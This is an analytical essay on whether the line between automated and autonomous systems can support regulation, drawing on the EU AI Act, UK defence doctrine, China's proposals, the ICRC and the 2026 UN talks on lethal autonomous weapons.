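# Whether the Distinction Between Automated and Autonomous Systems Can Support AI Regulation

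## What "automated" and "autonomous" mean, and what a legal line must do

Engineers, armed forces and lawmakers use "automated" and "autonomous" to classify machines that work without constant human control. An automated system, in the narrow sense, follows rules that people wrote in advance. "Autonomous" has two meanings that writers often confuse. It can mean that a machine acts without human intervention, or that it chooses its own course, which many people now take to mean that training rather than a programmer shaped its behaviour. In law, the choice of word can determine which machines need assurance (the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe or lawful for a stated use), how strict that assurance must be, and what counts as proof.

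A landmine is hard to classify as either automated or autonomous. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the mine's entire behaviour as one rule: if the weight on it is between two set values, detonate. Anyone can read that rule, and it was not learned through training. But no person chooses the particular victim at the moment of the explosion, so landmines meet the most widely accepted definitions of an autonomous weapon, as Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

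An image classifier that labels chest X-rays has no hand-written rule for separating a healthy lung from a diseased one. Training on labelled pictures set its parameters, often many millions of numbers, and someone who read them all would learn almost nothing about how it will label the next picture. But the classifier only displays a label, and a doctor decides what happens to the patient. If autonomy depends on where a machine's behaviour comes from, the classifier is autonomous and the mine is automated, but if it depends on who acts, the reverse is true.

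### Where behaviour comes from, and what the machine does alone

Where a system's behaviour comes from and whether a person stands between its output and its effect on the world are independent questions. Behaviour is rule-based when it is determined by instructions that people wrote and can read, and learned when it is determined by parameters set in training, from data or from trial and error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the second question to separate AI that only analyses and presents information from AI that makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. *Mind The Gap* (2026) gives a more mechanical definition for AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps with software tools. It defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the text a model produces and the command that the surrounding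 software executes.

Neither account depends on how the system came by its behaviour, so all four combinations are possible, and real systems occupy each of them.

| | A person acts on the output | The machine acts without a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based behaviour** | TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend | Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which attacks targets that match pre-programmed signatures |
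| **Learned behaviour** | Transpara, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist | Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on trained networks to interpret the road |

The cells fit individual functions better than whole machines. Boulanin argues that calling an entire system autonomous is imprecise, if not meaningless, because the same weapon may navigate alone but wait for a person's approval before it fires. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, reportedly needs human authorisation before it shoots at anyone. Origin is also mixed within a single machine. A driverless taxi, for example, runs a good deal of hand-written code around its neural networks.

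Ordinary usage does not separate the two questions, so the same machine can be called both automated and autonomous. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) calls a self-driving car autonomous because nobody can write an explicit rule for everything it may meet on its way to an address. An airliner's autopilot, by contrast, follows rules that engineers fixed in advance for every situation they anticipated. The engineers who write vehicle standards call the same car automated. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, and has done so since its first edition in 2014, according to *SAE Update* (2022), the magazine of the engineering association SAE. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) also prefers "automated driving", because people outside the system set its goals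 and rules.

The international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy even more strictly, as the ability of a system to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A taxi that drives where the passenger asked does neither, so both it and the landmine are "automated", a word the vocabulary applies to anything that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. This is far broader than the narrow sense of "automated", which is based on written rules.

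Lundgren and Wood trace part of the confusion to two traditions. Philosophers and lawyers tie autonomy to free agents who make genuine choices, while engineers mean only that a machine carries out a task without direct oversight. Other definitions combine several properties. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) uses "autonomous system" for one that adjusts closely to its situation, depends little or not at all on an operator in critical moments, and contains software that is hard to interpret. This definition suits the mobile robots that Adler and Klaes have in mind, but a statute that copied it would miss the mine, whose rule anyone can interpret, and the X-ray classifier, which depends entirely on its operator.

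### Determinism, prediction and change

Regulators often look to the distinction for some confidence that a machine will behave in use as it did under test. Whether it will depends on other properties, which need their own definitions. A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is predictable if a competent person can say in advance, within stated limits, what it will do. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change in use. Continuing learning (ISO/IEC's term is "continuous learning") is training that goes on after someone has approved the system or put it into use.

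Learned behaviour can be as deterministic as written code, because a frozen network is ordinary arithmetic with fixed numbers. A tiny network might multiply its two inputs by 0.8 and −0.5, add the results, and answer "yes" if the sum is above zero. Training found those two numbers, but inputs of 1 and 1 give 0.3, and therefore "yes", on every run. A large network does more of the same arithmetic with more numbers. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) explains that a single-threaded program, which executes its instructions one after another, computes a deterministic function of its inputs and stored values. A frozen network can run as such a program, although operators often run language models in ways that let the answers vary.

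Chance can also enter earlier, during training. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes how PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building networks, selects methods for running the training code fast, and how those selections can alter what the network learns. Two training runs on the same data may therefore produce different networks, though each network always gives the same output for the same input once its developer freezes it.

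Hand-written code can fail the same test. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) studies a software standard for cars. In its smallest example, one program sends another requests to set a stored value, add to it, and report it. By default, the platform runs each request in a separate thread, and the threads may run in any order. Suppose the value starts at 0 and the requests are to set it to 1, add 2, and report it. The reported value is 3 if the requests run in the written order, 0 if the report runs first, 1 if only the setting runs before the report, and 2 if only the addition does. The paper's hand-written program likewise printed one of four results.

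They then tested a demonstration brake assistant from the consortium that maintains the standard. Five components pass camera frames down a chain. Every 50 milliseconds, each component reads from a buffer that holds only one item, so a new frame may overwrite an old one before the next component has read it. Over 20 runs, the share of dropped or mismatched inputs ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%, averaging 5.60%, apparently because of small differences in when the components started. The consortium did not design the demonstration for real roads, and Menard and colleagues fixed the fault by timestamping messages and processing them in timestamp order. Still, an inspector who approved the original because people had written its rules would have missed a serious defect.

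Determinism does not guarantee predictability either. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) treat computers as deterministic and observe that the processor and memory loads of some simple programs are easy to forecast, while those of gcc, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, are not. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* gives the example of a pendulum under a periodic push, which may become unpredictable while still obeying deterministic laws. Conversely, a system that makes random choices can still produce a fairly predictable outcome. Boulanin describes a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that it does not repeat a useless move forever. Its owner cannot predict which way it will turn but can be fairly sure that it will get away from the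 obstacle. Boulanin adds that designers seldom use such random choices in safety-critical systems.

Lee also points out that determinism is a property of a model of a machine, such as its program, and never strictly of the physical machine. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and make the hardware depart from what the program specifies. If a rule requires a system to be deterministic, a certificate of determinism therefore covers only the program.

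Continuing learning is the only property on this list that depends on learned behaviour, but many learned systems lack it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU's definition of an AI system lists autonomy separately from adaptiveness after deployment. Lundgren and Wood give a practical reason to keep them separate. If "autonomous" included learning in use, every autonomous weapon would be close to untestable by definition, which would settle in advance the debate about whether such weapons can be lawful.

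### What a line can decide, and how to judge one

A line in a regulation can do three jobs. It can set the scope, meaning who or what the rules cover. ISO/SAE's taxonomy, for instance, excludes automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only briefly, and systems that only warn the driver. A line can also set how strict the rules are. Adler and Klaes describe the safety integrity levels in industrial safety standards, which rise with the risk of a malfunction. At the highest level, a safety function should fail no more than about once in 10,000 demands, though the standards apply this target only to random hardware faults. Finally, a line can set the kind of evidence an assessor accepts. The same standards list approved measures for each level, but these were designed for hand-programmed software. For learned components, Adler and Klaes instead propose assurance cases, in which the developer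 argues from evidence to a claim and states the assumptions.

A distinction can do one of these jobs without doing another. An inspector who knows that a component is learned knows that reading the code will not be enough, and that a different kind of evidence is needed. The inspector still does not know whether a mistake would spoil a photograph or kill a pedestrian.

A good line should track risk, so that legal duties fall on the more dangerous systems. Lundgren and Wood fault the broad definition of autonomous weapons on this point because it could cover both a missile-armed drone and a propaganda chatbot. Two competent assessors should also reach the same answer about the same machine. Boulanin doubts that they would, because experts dispute the boundaries between automatic, automated and autonomous systems, and it has proved hard in practice to measure which category a system belongs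 to.

*Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), a small Swedish study, combined a review of 45 papers with a focus group of eight people recruited through a network of software testers, and interviews with five others from the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries who had worked with autonomous systems. The five interviewees disagreed about whether a rule-based system can be autonomous. Some said a system must be able to evolve its own behaviour without anyone having programmed the change. Others said written rules can still give a system some autonomy if it handles certain situations by itself. Two software architects, interviewed together, would accept a rule-based system "as long as they offer the intelligence and autonomy in handling the tasks", a nearly circular test because it uses autonomy to define autonomy.

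Song and colleagues treat the disagreement as one of degree, with rule-based systems lower on a scale and self-evolving ones at the top. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't help an assessor much, because a legal duty needs a cut-off and the same people could disagree about where to put it. The scale also combines origin and action, so a landmine has no obvious place on it. Five interviewees are too few to show how common the disagreement is, but they do show that it persists among people who have worked with such systems.

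A legal line must also be hard to evade. One way to evade it is to define the regulated class so narrowly that it is empty. An earlier British doctrine required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent", so the government could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Another way is to add a person who exercises no real oversight. Reed and colleagues warn that staff who must approve an AI's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them, so that a nominally advisory system in effect makes the decisions. ISO/SAE's taxonomy assigns roles according to the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. Assessors can apply that rule consistently, but it also lets a manufacturer assign the watching to someone who predictably will not do it.

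Careless wording can leave cases uncovered even when nobody intends to evade the rule. Lundgren and Wood note that a rule for weapons that "can" select and engage targets does not, on a strict reading, cover a malfunctioning weapon, so they add the words "if properly functioning". bidt's *autonomous systems*, an entry by a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, finds a similar flaw in the EU's new machinery rules. These define autonomous mobile machinery partly by its having all essential safety functions in operation, so a machine whose safety function failed would no longer count as autonomous, although the failure should affect only whether it counts as safe.

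There are four competing places to draw the line. A line based on the origin of behaviour would put special duties on systems that learn their behaviour but not on those that follow written rules. A line based on action without a human would depend on whether someone must approve what the machine does before it takes effect, regardless of where its behaviour came from. A line based on harm from failure would grade the duties by how bad the consequences of a malfunction could be, regardless of the first two criteria. A line based on change after approval would separate systems that stay as they were when assessed from those that keep learning or that their developers keep modifying.

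## The case for a line between written rules and learned behaviour

An inspector can find out what a rule-based machine will do by reading its instructions. The argument for drawing a line between written rules and learned behaviour starts from this point and has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People can read written rules, trace each rule to the requirement it serves, and check it before the machine goes into use.
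2. Nobody can check in that way the parameters that training has set.
3. If assessors cannot check how a system produces its behaviour, its developer owes them some other proof that the system is safe or lawful.
4. Therefore, learned systems need duties that rule-based systems do not.

A light barrier on a factory press illustrates the first premise. The press must not move while someone's hand is inside it, and the program needs only one rule to meet that requirement: if something breaks the beam, cut the power. An inspector can find that rule, match it to the requirement, then break the beam and watch the press stop. Aircraft software certification also relies on matching code to requirements. Adler and Klaes found in 2022 that, under European machinery standards, a manufacturer could hardly show compliance if a safety function depended on machine learning.

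Suppose the manufacturer replaces the light barrier with a camera and a network trained to recognise people. The requirement is the same, but no line in the network corresponds to "hand" or "person". In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) write that such models have up to trillions of interacting parameters and that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. If the network misses a worker in a reflective jacket, the inspector cannot look up the faulty parameter, and a successful test with one jacket tells the inspector little about whether the network will recognise a worker in another. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers had taken many of the usual precautions.

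The third premise is hard to dispute. The argument is weakest in the step to the conclusion, which works only if written rules can in fact be checked and learned parameters cannot. Governments that have tried to write a line between the two into policy have had trouble with this condition.

### The British doctrine of 2017

The first premise is part of a definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017), a manual for commanders and planners. The manual defines an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defines an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings, and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still supervise it. The system's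 individual actions may be unpredictable even though its overall activity will be predictable. The manual therefore uses "autonomous" in its second sense, a machine that chooses its own course.

These two definitions leave a large gap. A missile that uses a trained network to recognise tanks is not automated, because it does not follow a set of rules that anyone knows. It is not autonomous either, because recognising a tank requires far less than understanding a commander's intent. The doctrine therefore fails to classify the weapons for which the readability argument matters most.

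The ministry tied the words "automated" and "autonomous" to its policy on autonomous weapons and its reading of international law. In the same chapter, it stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and did not expect them to exist for many years, if at all. The campaign group Article 36 objected in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that such a futuristic definition undermined the pledge. Under that definition, the UK gave up very little, because nobody could build the weapons it renounced.

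*AI in the UK*, a House of Lords select committee report published in April 2018, addresses the same complaint. Its witnesses disagreed about whether Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales said it is, because it decides which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, disagreed because he considered it a fairly simple computational system. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at Chatham House, came closest to defending a line based on written rules. She argued that a weapon told to look for certain features is not "genuinely autonomous", since it acts on a predictable program. Sharkey also told the committee that arms manufacturers emphasise the autonomy of their products in marketing and downplay it before the United Nations, which is what one would expect if nobody can verify such claims.

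The committee compared the British definition with those of seven other states and the Holy See, and found that none set as high a threshold. It concluded that all the others were based on human involvement, though this is not quite true of Italy's, which also required systems to decide from their "own learning and rules" and to adapt independently of any pre-programming. The committee recommended that the government adopt, within eight months, a definition similar to the others. It did not question the claim that known rules make a system's output predictable.

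The UK Government replied in June 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change the definition, and added that the UN talks had not agreed on one. A later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, also cited the lack of international consensus. But Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a new ministry paper on teams of people and machines.

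By 2022 officials were defining autonomy differently. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, gives the definition used by the ministry's own laboratory, under which an autonomous system uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions and can respond to situations that nobody pre-programmed. This definition keeps the contrast with written rules but no longer requires the system to understand intent. A UK Government strategy of the same year replaced the two categories with a five-step scale of how much the machine does by itself, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous".

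The 2017 definition no longer stands. The UK Ministry of Defence's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) marks the manual as withdrawn and superseded by *UK Air Power*. Watts already treated it as withdrawn in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a second Lords committee in April 2023. He noted that the manual had classed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, as merely "automated". He also noted that *UK Air Power* repeated the old assurance, now worded to deny that the UK had "armed autonomous aircraft systems". The UK was therefore still giving the assurance after withdrawing the definition that had given it meaning.

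That second committee complained instead that the UK now had no operational definition at all, as its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), explains. The ministry had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international discussions. The committee proposed a definition that does not refer to learning or rules. Under it, a weapon is fully autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator.

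In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024), ministers refused to adopt an official definition because they feared campaigners would treat it as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. Such a ban, they feared, might cover systems because of what they could do, even if their operators prevented them from doing it. Ministers thus openly admitted that the choice of words was partly a negotiating position. In the Lords debate that April, one speaker understood the government to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous" but complained that this still left terms such as "goals" and "unpredictable" to be settled (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

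The British experience is evidence against one way of drawing the line. Most of the criticism was about "higher-level intent", a criterion that nobody could test and no weapon could meet. A definition based on whether training had shaped a weapon's behaviour would have avoided both problems.

### What "infers" covers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not separate automated from autonomous systems, but its definition of an "AI system" serves a similar purpose, because most of the Act's duties apply only to software that meets it. Article 3(1) has seven elements, and six of them exclude very little software; a payroll program could meet all six. A "machine-based" system is anything that runs on a computer. "Varying levels of autonomy" uses the word in its first sense, acting without human intervention, and under Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages before the articles,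 some degree of independence from people is enough. The system "may" adapt after deployment, so a frozen model also qualifies. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they need only be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Nolte and colleagues object that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be considered to infer predictions or decisions from its inputs. Recital 12 partly answers this objection by excluding systems that rest on rules defined solely by natural persons to execute operations automatically, and by connecting inference with the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. These two provisions alone would draw a fairly clear line between written rules and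 learned behaviour, but the recital also counts logic-based and knowledge-based approaches as ways to infer, and these usually work on rules that people wrote. The recital is also not binding by itself, although it helps courts to interpret the article.

The European Commission tried to settle the boundary in non-binding guidelines issued in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, such as ordinary spreadsheets and databases, and programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program. They also exclude very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and certain systems for mathematical optimisation.

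The Commission still counts expert systems as AI. Its example is an early kind of medical program. The builders interviewed doctors, wrote the doctors' knowledge down as rules, and added an engine that chains the rules to reach a conclusion about a patient. One rule might link fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another might link suspected meningitis to an urgent test. The engine can then derive the need for the test from the fever and stiff neck, even though nobody wrote a rule linking them directly. The Commission treats this as reasoning, which goes beyond carrying out fixed steps.

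That idea is coherent, but it draws a different line from the four-step argument. A doctor could read every rule in the medical program and follow the chain by hand. Adler and Klaes, who commented on the Commission's earlier draft of the Act, would have left readable expert systems out of "AI" for that reason, although the draft listed expert systems by name. The Commission's boundary looks even stranger when applied to the chess program, which also combines rules that people wrote to reach moves that nobody wrote down. Those moves are much harder to foresee than the meningitis test.

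Regression has the opposite problem. A linear regression fits a formula to data, for example by finding that each extra year of a car's age lowers its price by a certain amount. An algorithm sets those numbers, so this is plainly learned behaviour. Yet the guidelines name linear and logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside the definition, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The passage concerns systems that improve or approximate mathematical optimisation, and a cautious lawyer might apply it only to those. On a broader reading, a bank that scored borrowers with a logistic regression would fall outside the Act, while a rival that used a small neural network for this would face the duties for high-risk systems, since the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

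Nolte and colleagues prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. It covers models that generate a prediction or inference "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They read it as including all machine learning and excluding systems that only apply predefined rules, but also as including older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a store of knowledge. So even this definition, which safety engineers wrote for a narrower purpose, does not quite separate written rules from learned behaviour.

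### China's criterion of learning beyond expectations

China has proposed a version of the line for weapons, based partly on whether they learn during use. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* lists five characteristics that China put forward at UN talks in 2018, when it endorsed a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The first four are that the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention for the entire task, cannot be stopped once it has started, and kills regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is that it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". In a 2022 working paper, China presented the same five as characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

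This criterion covers much less than the readability argument would. A missile that uses a frozen network to recognise tanks has learned behaviour, and nobody can read its parameters, but it would pass because it learns nothing after launch. China is concerned only with continuing learning that takes a weapon beyond what its makers foresaw. An assessor would have trouble applying that test before the weapon is used, because any function the assessor could describe in advance would not be unexpected.

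The other four characteristics narrow the class further. Wyatt points out that the Phalanx falls outside it because a supervisor can override the gun, and that international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately. He also doubts that any state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, China's ban has the same weakness as the British pledge. Wyatt treats the announcement as an example of how states use definitions to gain influence over the development of such weapons.

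### Where readability and origin part company

Britain, the EU and China all chose awkward wording, and better drafting could fix some of the resulting problems. A deeper problem is that whether people wrote a system doesn't determine whether people can check it.

A traditional chess program follows a short set of rules that a patient reader can understand in an afternoon. It lists the legal moves, looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position with a human-written formula, and picks the move with the best score against the opponent's best replies. But its programmers cannot say what it will play in a difficult position without running it, because they would need to be as good at chess as the program is.

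Rules for safety functions are usually much simpler than that, and engineers keep them simple on purpose. Even so, checking every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, which a computer checking a million a second can get through in about one second. With 60 inputs, the same computer needs more than 36,000 years. Engineers can prove some properties of a program without trying every case, but this is much easier if they designed the program with such proofs in mind. The first premise is therefore true of rules that someone has deliberately kept checkable, but not of written rules in general, as the hand-written brake assistant that dropped camera frames has already shown.

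Rules can also be readable but wrong about the world. Adler and Klaes give the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. If the engineers did not think of cyclists, the robot's evasive manoeuvre may be inadequate when one appears. An inspector who traces every rule to a requirement will not find the mistake, because the requirement is missing too. Nolte and colleagues accept that properties of training data, such as how well the examples cover the situations a car will meet, raise problems specific to learned systems. But their main point is that much of the difficulty of assuring automated vehicles comes from the open world, which no developer can fully foresee, whether the software is trained or hand-written.

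The second premise also has exceptions. Suppose a bank trains a small decision tree on its past loans, and the resulting tree refuses anyone who missed two payments last year, refuses anyone else whose debts exceed 45% of income, and accepts the rest. Every number in it came from training. But the model fits in a sentence, anyone can predict its answer for any applicant, and a loan officer might have written the same policy. An auditor who saw only the printed rules could not tell whether a person wrote them or training produced them.

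The tree's origin still matters in one respect. According to the first premise, people can trace a rule to the requirement it serves as well as read it. If a loan officer chose the limit of 45%, the auditor can ask why. The only explanation for the trained tree's limit is that 45% fitted the bank's records best, and those records may contain the prejudices of earlier loan officers. Written rules can be just as arbitrary, but the people who wrote them can be made to defend them. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the training data even when the model is easy to read.

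The two questions are even more likely to have different answers when a language model writes the software. A model can produce a program of ordinary instructions that any programmer can read, though no person wrote them. Under Recital 12, the program's rules are arguably not "defined solely by natural persons", so the exclusion might not cover it, even if an identical program written by a person would be exempt. Someone who cares about readability would have no reason to treat the two programs differently.

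Defenders can accept all these exceptions and answer that a regulator needs a line that is easy to apply. Whether training set any of the numbers on which a safety function depends is a factual question. An assessor can usually settle it from the developer's records in a day, and two assessors will usually agree. Deciding whether a competent person can predict what the system will do takes experts, time and an argument about what counts as competent. Legislators often prefer a rough rule for this reason. A driving age of 17 excludes some careful 16-year-olds and admits some reckless 20-year-olds, but nobody proposes to measure every applicant's maturity. Most large networks are unreadable and most small safety programs are checkable, so the rough line would be right much more often than wrong.

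This is a good reply, but it supports only a plain question about training. The British test of "higher-level intent" and the EU's "infers" are harder to apply, and the Commission needed a separate set of guidelines to explain the second. A mistake is fairly harmless if the answer decides what kind of evidence a developer must produce. The bank with the three-line tree would hand over its training data and a printout of the model, and the assessor would soon be satisfied. Mistakes are more serious if the answer decides who is covered at all, because a sprawling hand-written system that nobody understands would then need no assurance. Developers would also have a reason to move their products across the line without making them any safer. They could train a model and then copy its behaviour into a table with millions of entries, which would formally consist of explicit rules but be no easier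 to understand. Engineers have built the same collision-avoidance logic both as a table and as a network.

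## The case for a line at what the machine does without a human

A line based on action would treat that table and that network alike. It would distinguish collision-avoidance logic that instructs a pilot to climb from logic that moves the aircraft's controls itself. On this view, regulation should apply when people hand a consequential act over to a machine, such as firing on a target or driving through traffic, regardless of how the machine's behaviour was produced. "Autonomous" here has its first meaning, acting without human intervention.

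The main argument for the view is that a person who carries out an act can look at the situation first. A soldier about to fire on a lorry may notice that it is full of children. A mine can't notice them, and they are no safer because someone could have read its trigger rule beforehand. An inspector can learn from readable rules how a machine will respond to each input, but not which inputs it will encounter.

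### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The definition appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as a certain weight or radar signature. The weapon may be technically simple and need not use AI, so the definition covers mines, some loitering munitions, the close-in guns that protect ships, and the active protection systems that defend vehicles.

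The paper excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or that lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but do not apply force.

The ICRC draws the line here because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. It argues that the law on attacks requires human judgement about the particular context. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, throughout the area and period in which it operates, would be lawful. This is only realistic with tight limits on the targets, area and duration. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and those that nobody can adequately predict, and that imposes such limits on the rest.

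### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

States have been trying to agree on similar wording in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks. The December 2025 version is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, discusses the June 2026 version in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and quotes the main sentence of the adopted version in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

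| | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the parts belong together** | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | weapons and components "operating together" |
| **What the system does** | it "can identify, select, and engage a target" | the same | it "is capable of" the same three things, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
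| **Who does not intervene** | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |
| **Human choices that leave the weapon in the class** | setting the target's parameters | choosing a set of potential targets or their characteristics | the same |
| **Human choices that take it out** | none stated | choosing the target in advance | choosing a specific target or "specific group of targets" |

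None of these formulas refers to AI or training. The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025, and the chair restored it that December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* lists the restoration among the changes he explained to delegations at the start of 2026.

The group adopted the final wording as paragraph 25 of its report. The formal date of adoption is 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

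A late change replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together" in describing the parts of a system. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new phrase had the same meaning. Sari doubts this in his EJIL: Talk! post, because different sensors and computers in a modern network may contribute to each attack, and it may not be possible to know in advance which ones will. "Operating together" might cover any of them.

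According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also read several understandings into the record before the adoption. Under these, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals that relied on these criteria but did not adopt them. A definition based on purpose or function would have been easy to evade, because a manufacturer could describe a missile as designed for targets that an operator has chosen, even if a software setting let it search for its own.

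The last row of the table caused more trouble. If an officer tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain type in a valley, the weapon remains in the class because it finds the individual tanks itself, but it falls outside the class if the officer has chosen one particular tank. A "specific group of targets" lies between these cases. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Nobody has singled out each tank, but the tanks are together in place and time. Norway did not think that three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield would form such a group.

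The chair's recorded understanding is that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, as they would with a particular formation. Specifying a category within which the weapon selects what to attack is not enough. The convoy meets this requirement, but it is unclear whether the three scattered combatants do, because the attackers have determined them but they are not a formation. Bangladesh had asked for "a group of specific targets", which would have required people to determine every member.

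In the United Nations transcript of the previous day, Ireland objected that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels and searches. It therefore saw the exclusion as a loophole for some problematic systems. A convoy that was purely military at noon, for example, may include refugees by two o'clock. Several states wanted the exclusion to depend also on the moment, timing or circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that the essential question is who determines the target. China pointed out that users of passively triggered weapons, which have existed since the First World War, never know the moment of engagement. In China's view, making the moment a condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the class.

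The weapons China had in mind presumably include mines, which the ICRC calls autonomous. Paragraph 25 does not clearly settle that disagreement, because a pressure plate selects its victim in the ICRC's sense, but a government could plausibly deny that the plate "identifies" anything.

At the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

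### How the Pentagon divides weapons

The phrase "select and engage" comes from American policy. Wyatt traces the most common definition of these weapons to Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* still relied on the 2023 version in August 2026.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by its operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that allows a person to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Many fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target after launch, count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it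 likely that the seeker will find only the intended target.

The US directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and another covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines, which are the ICRC's simplest example of an autonomous weapon.

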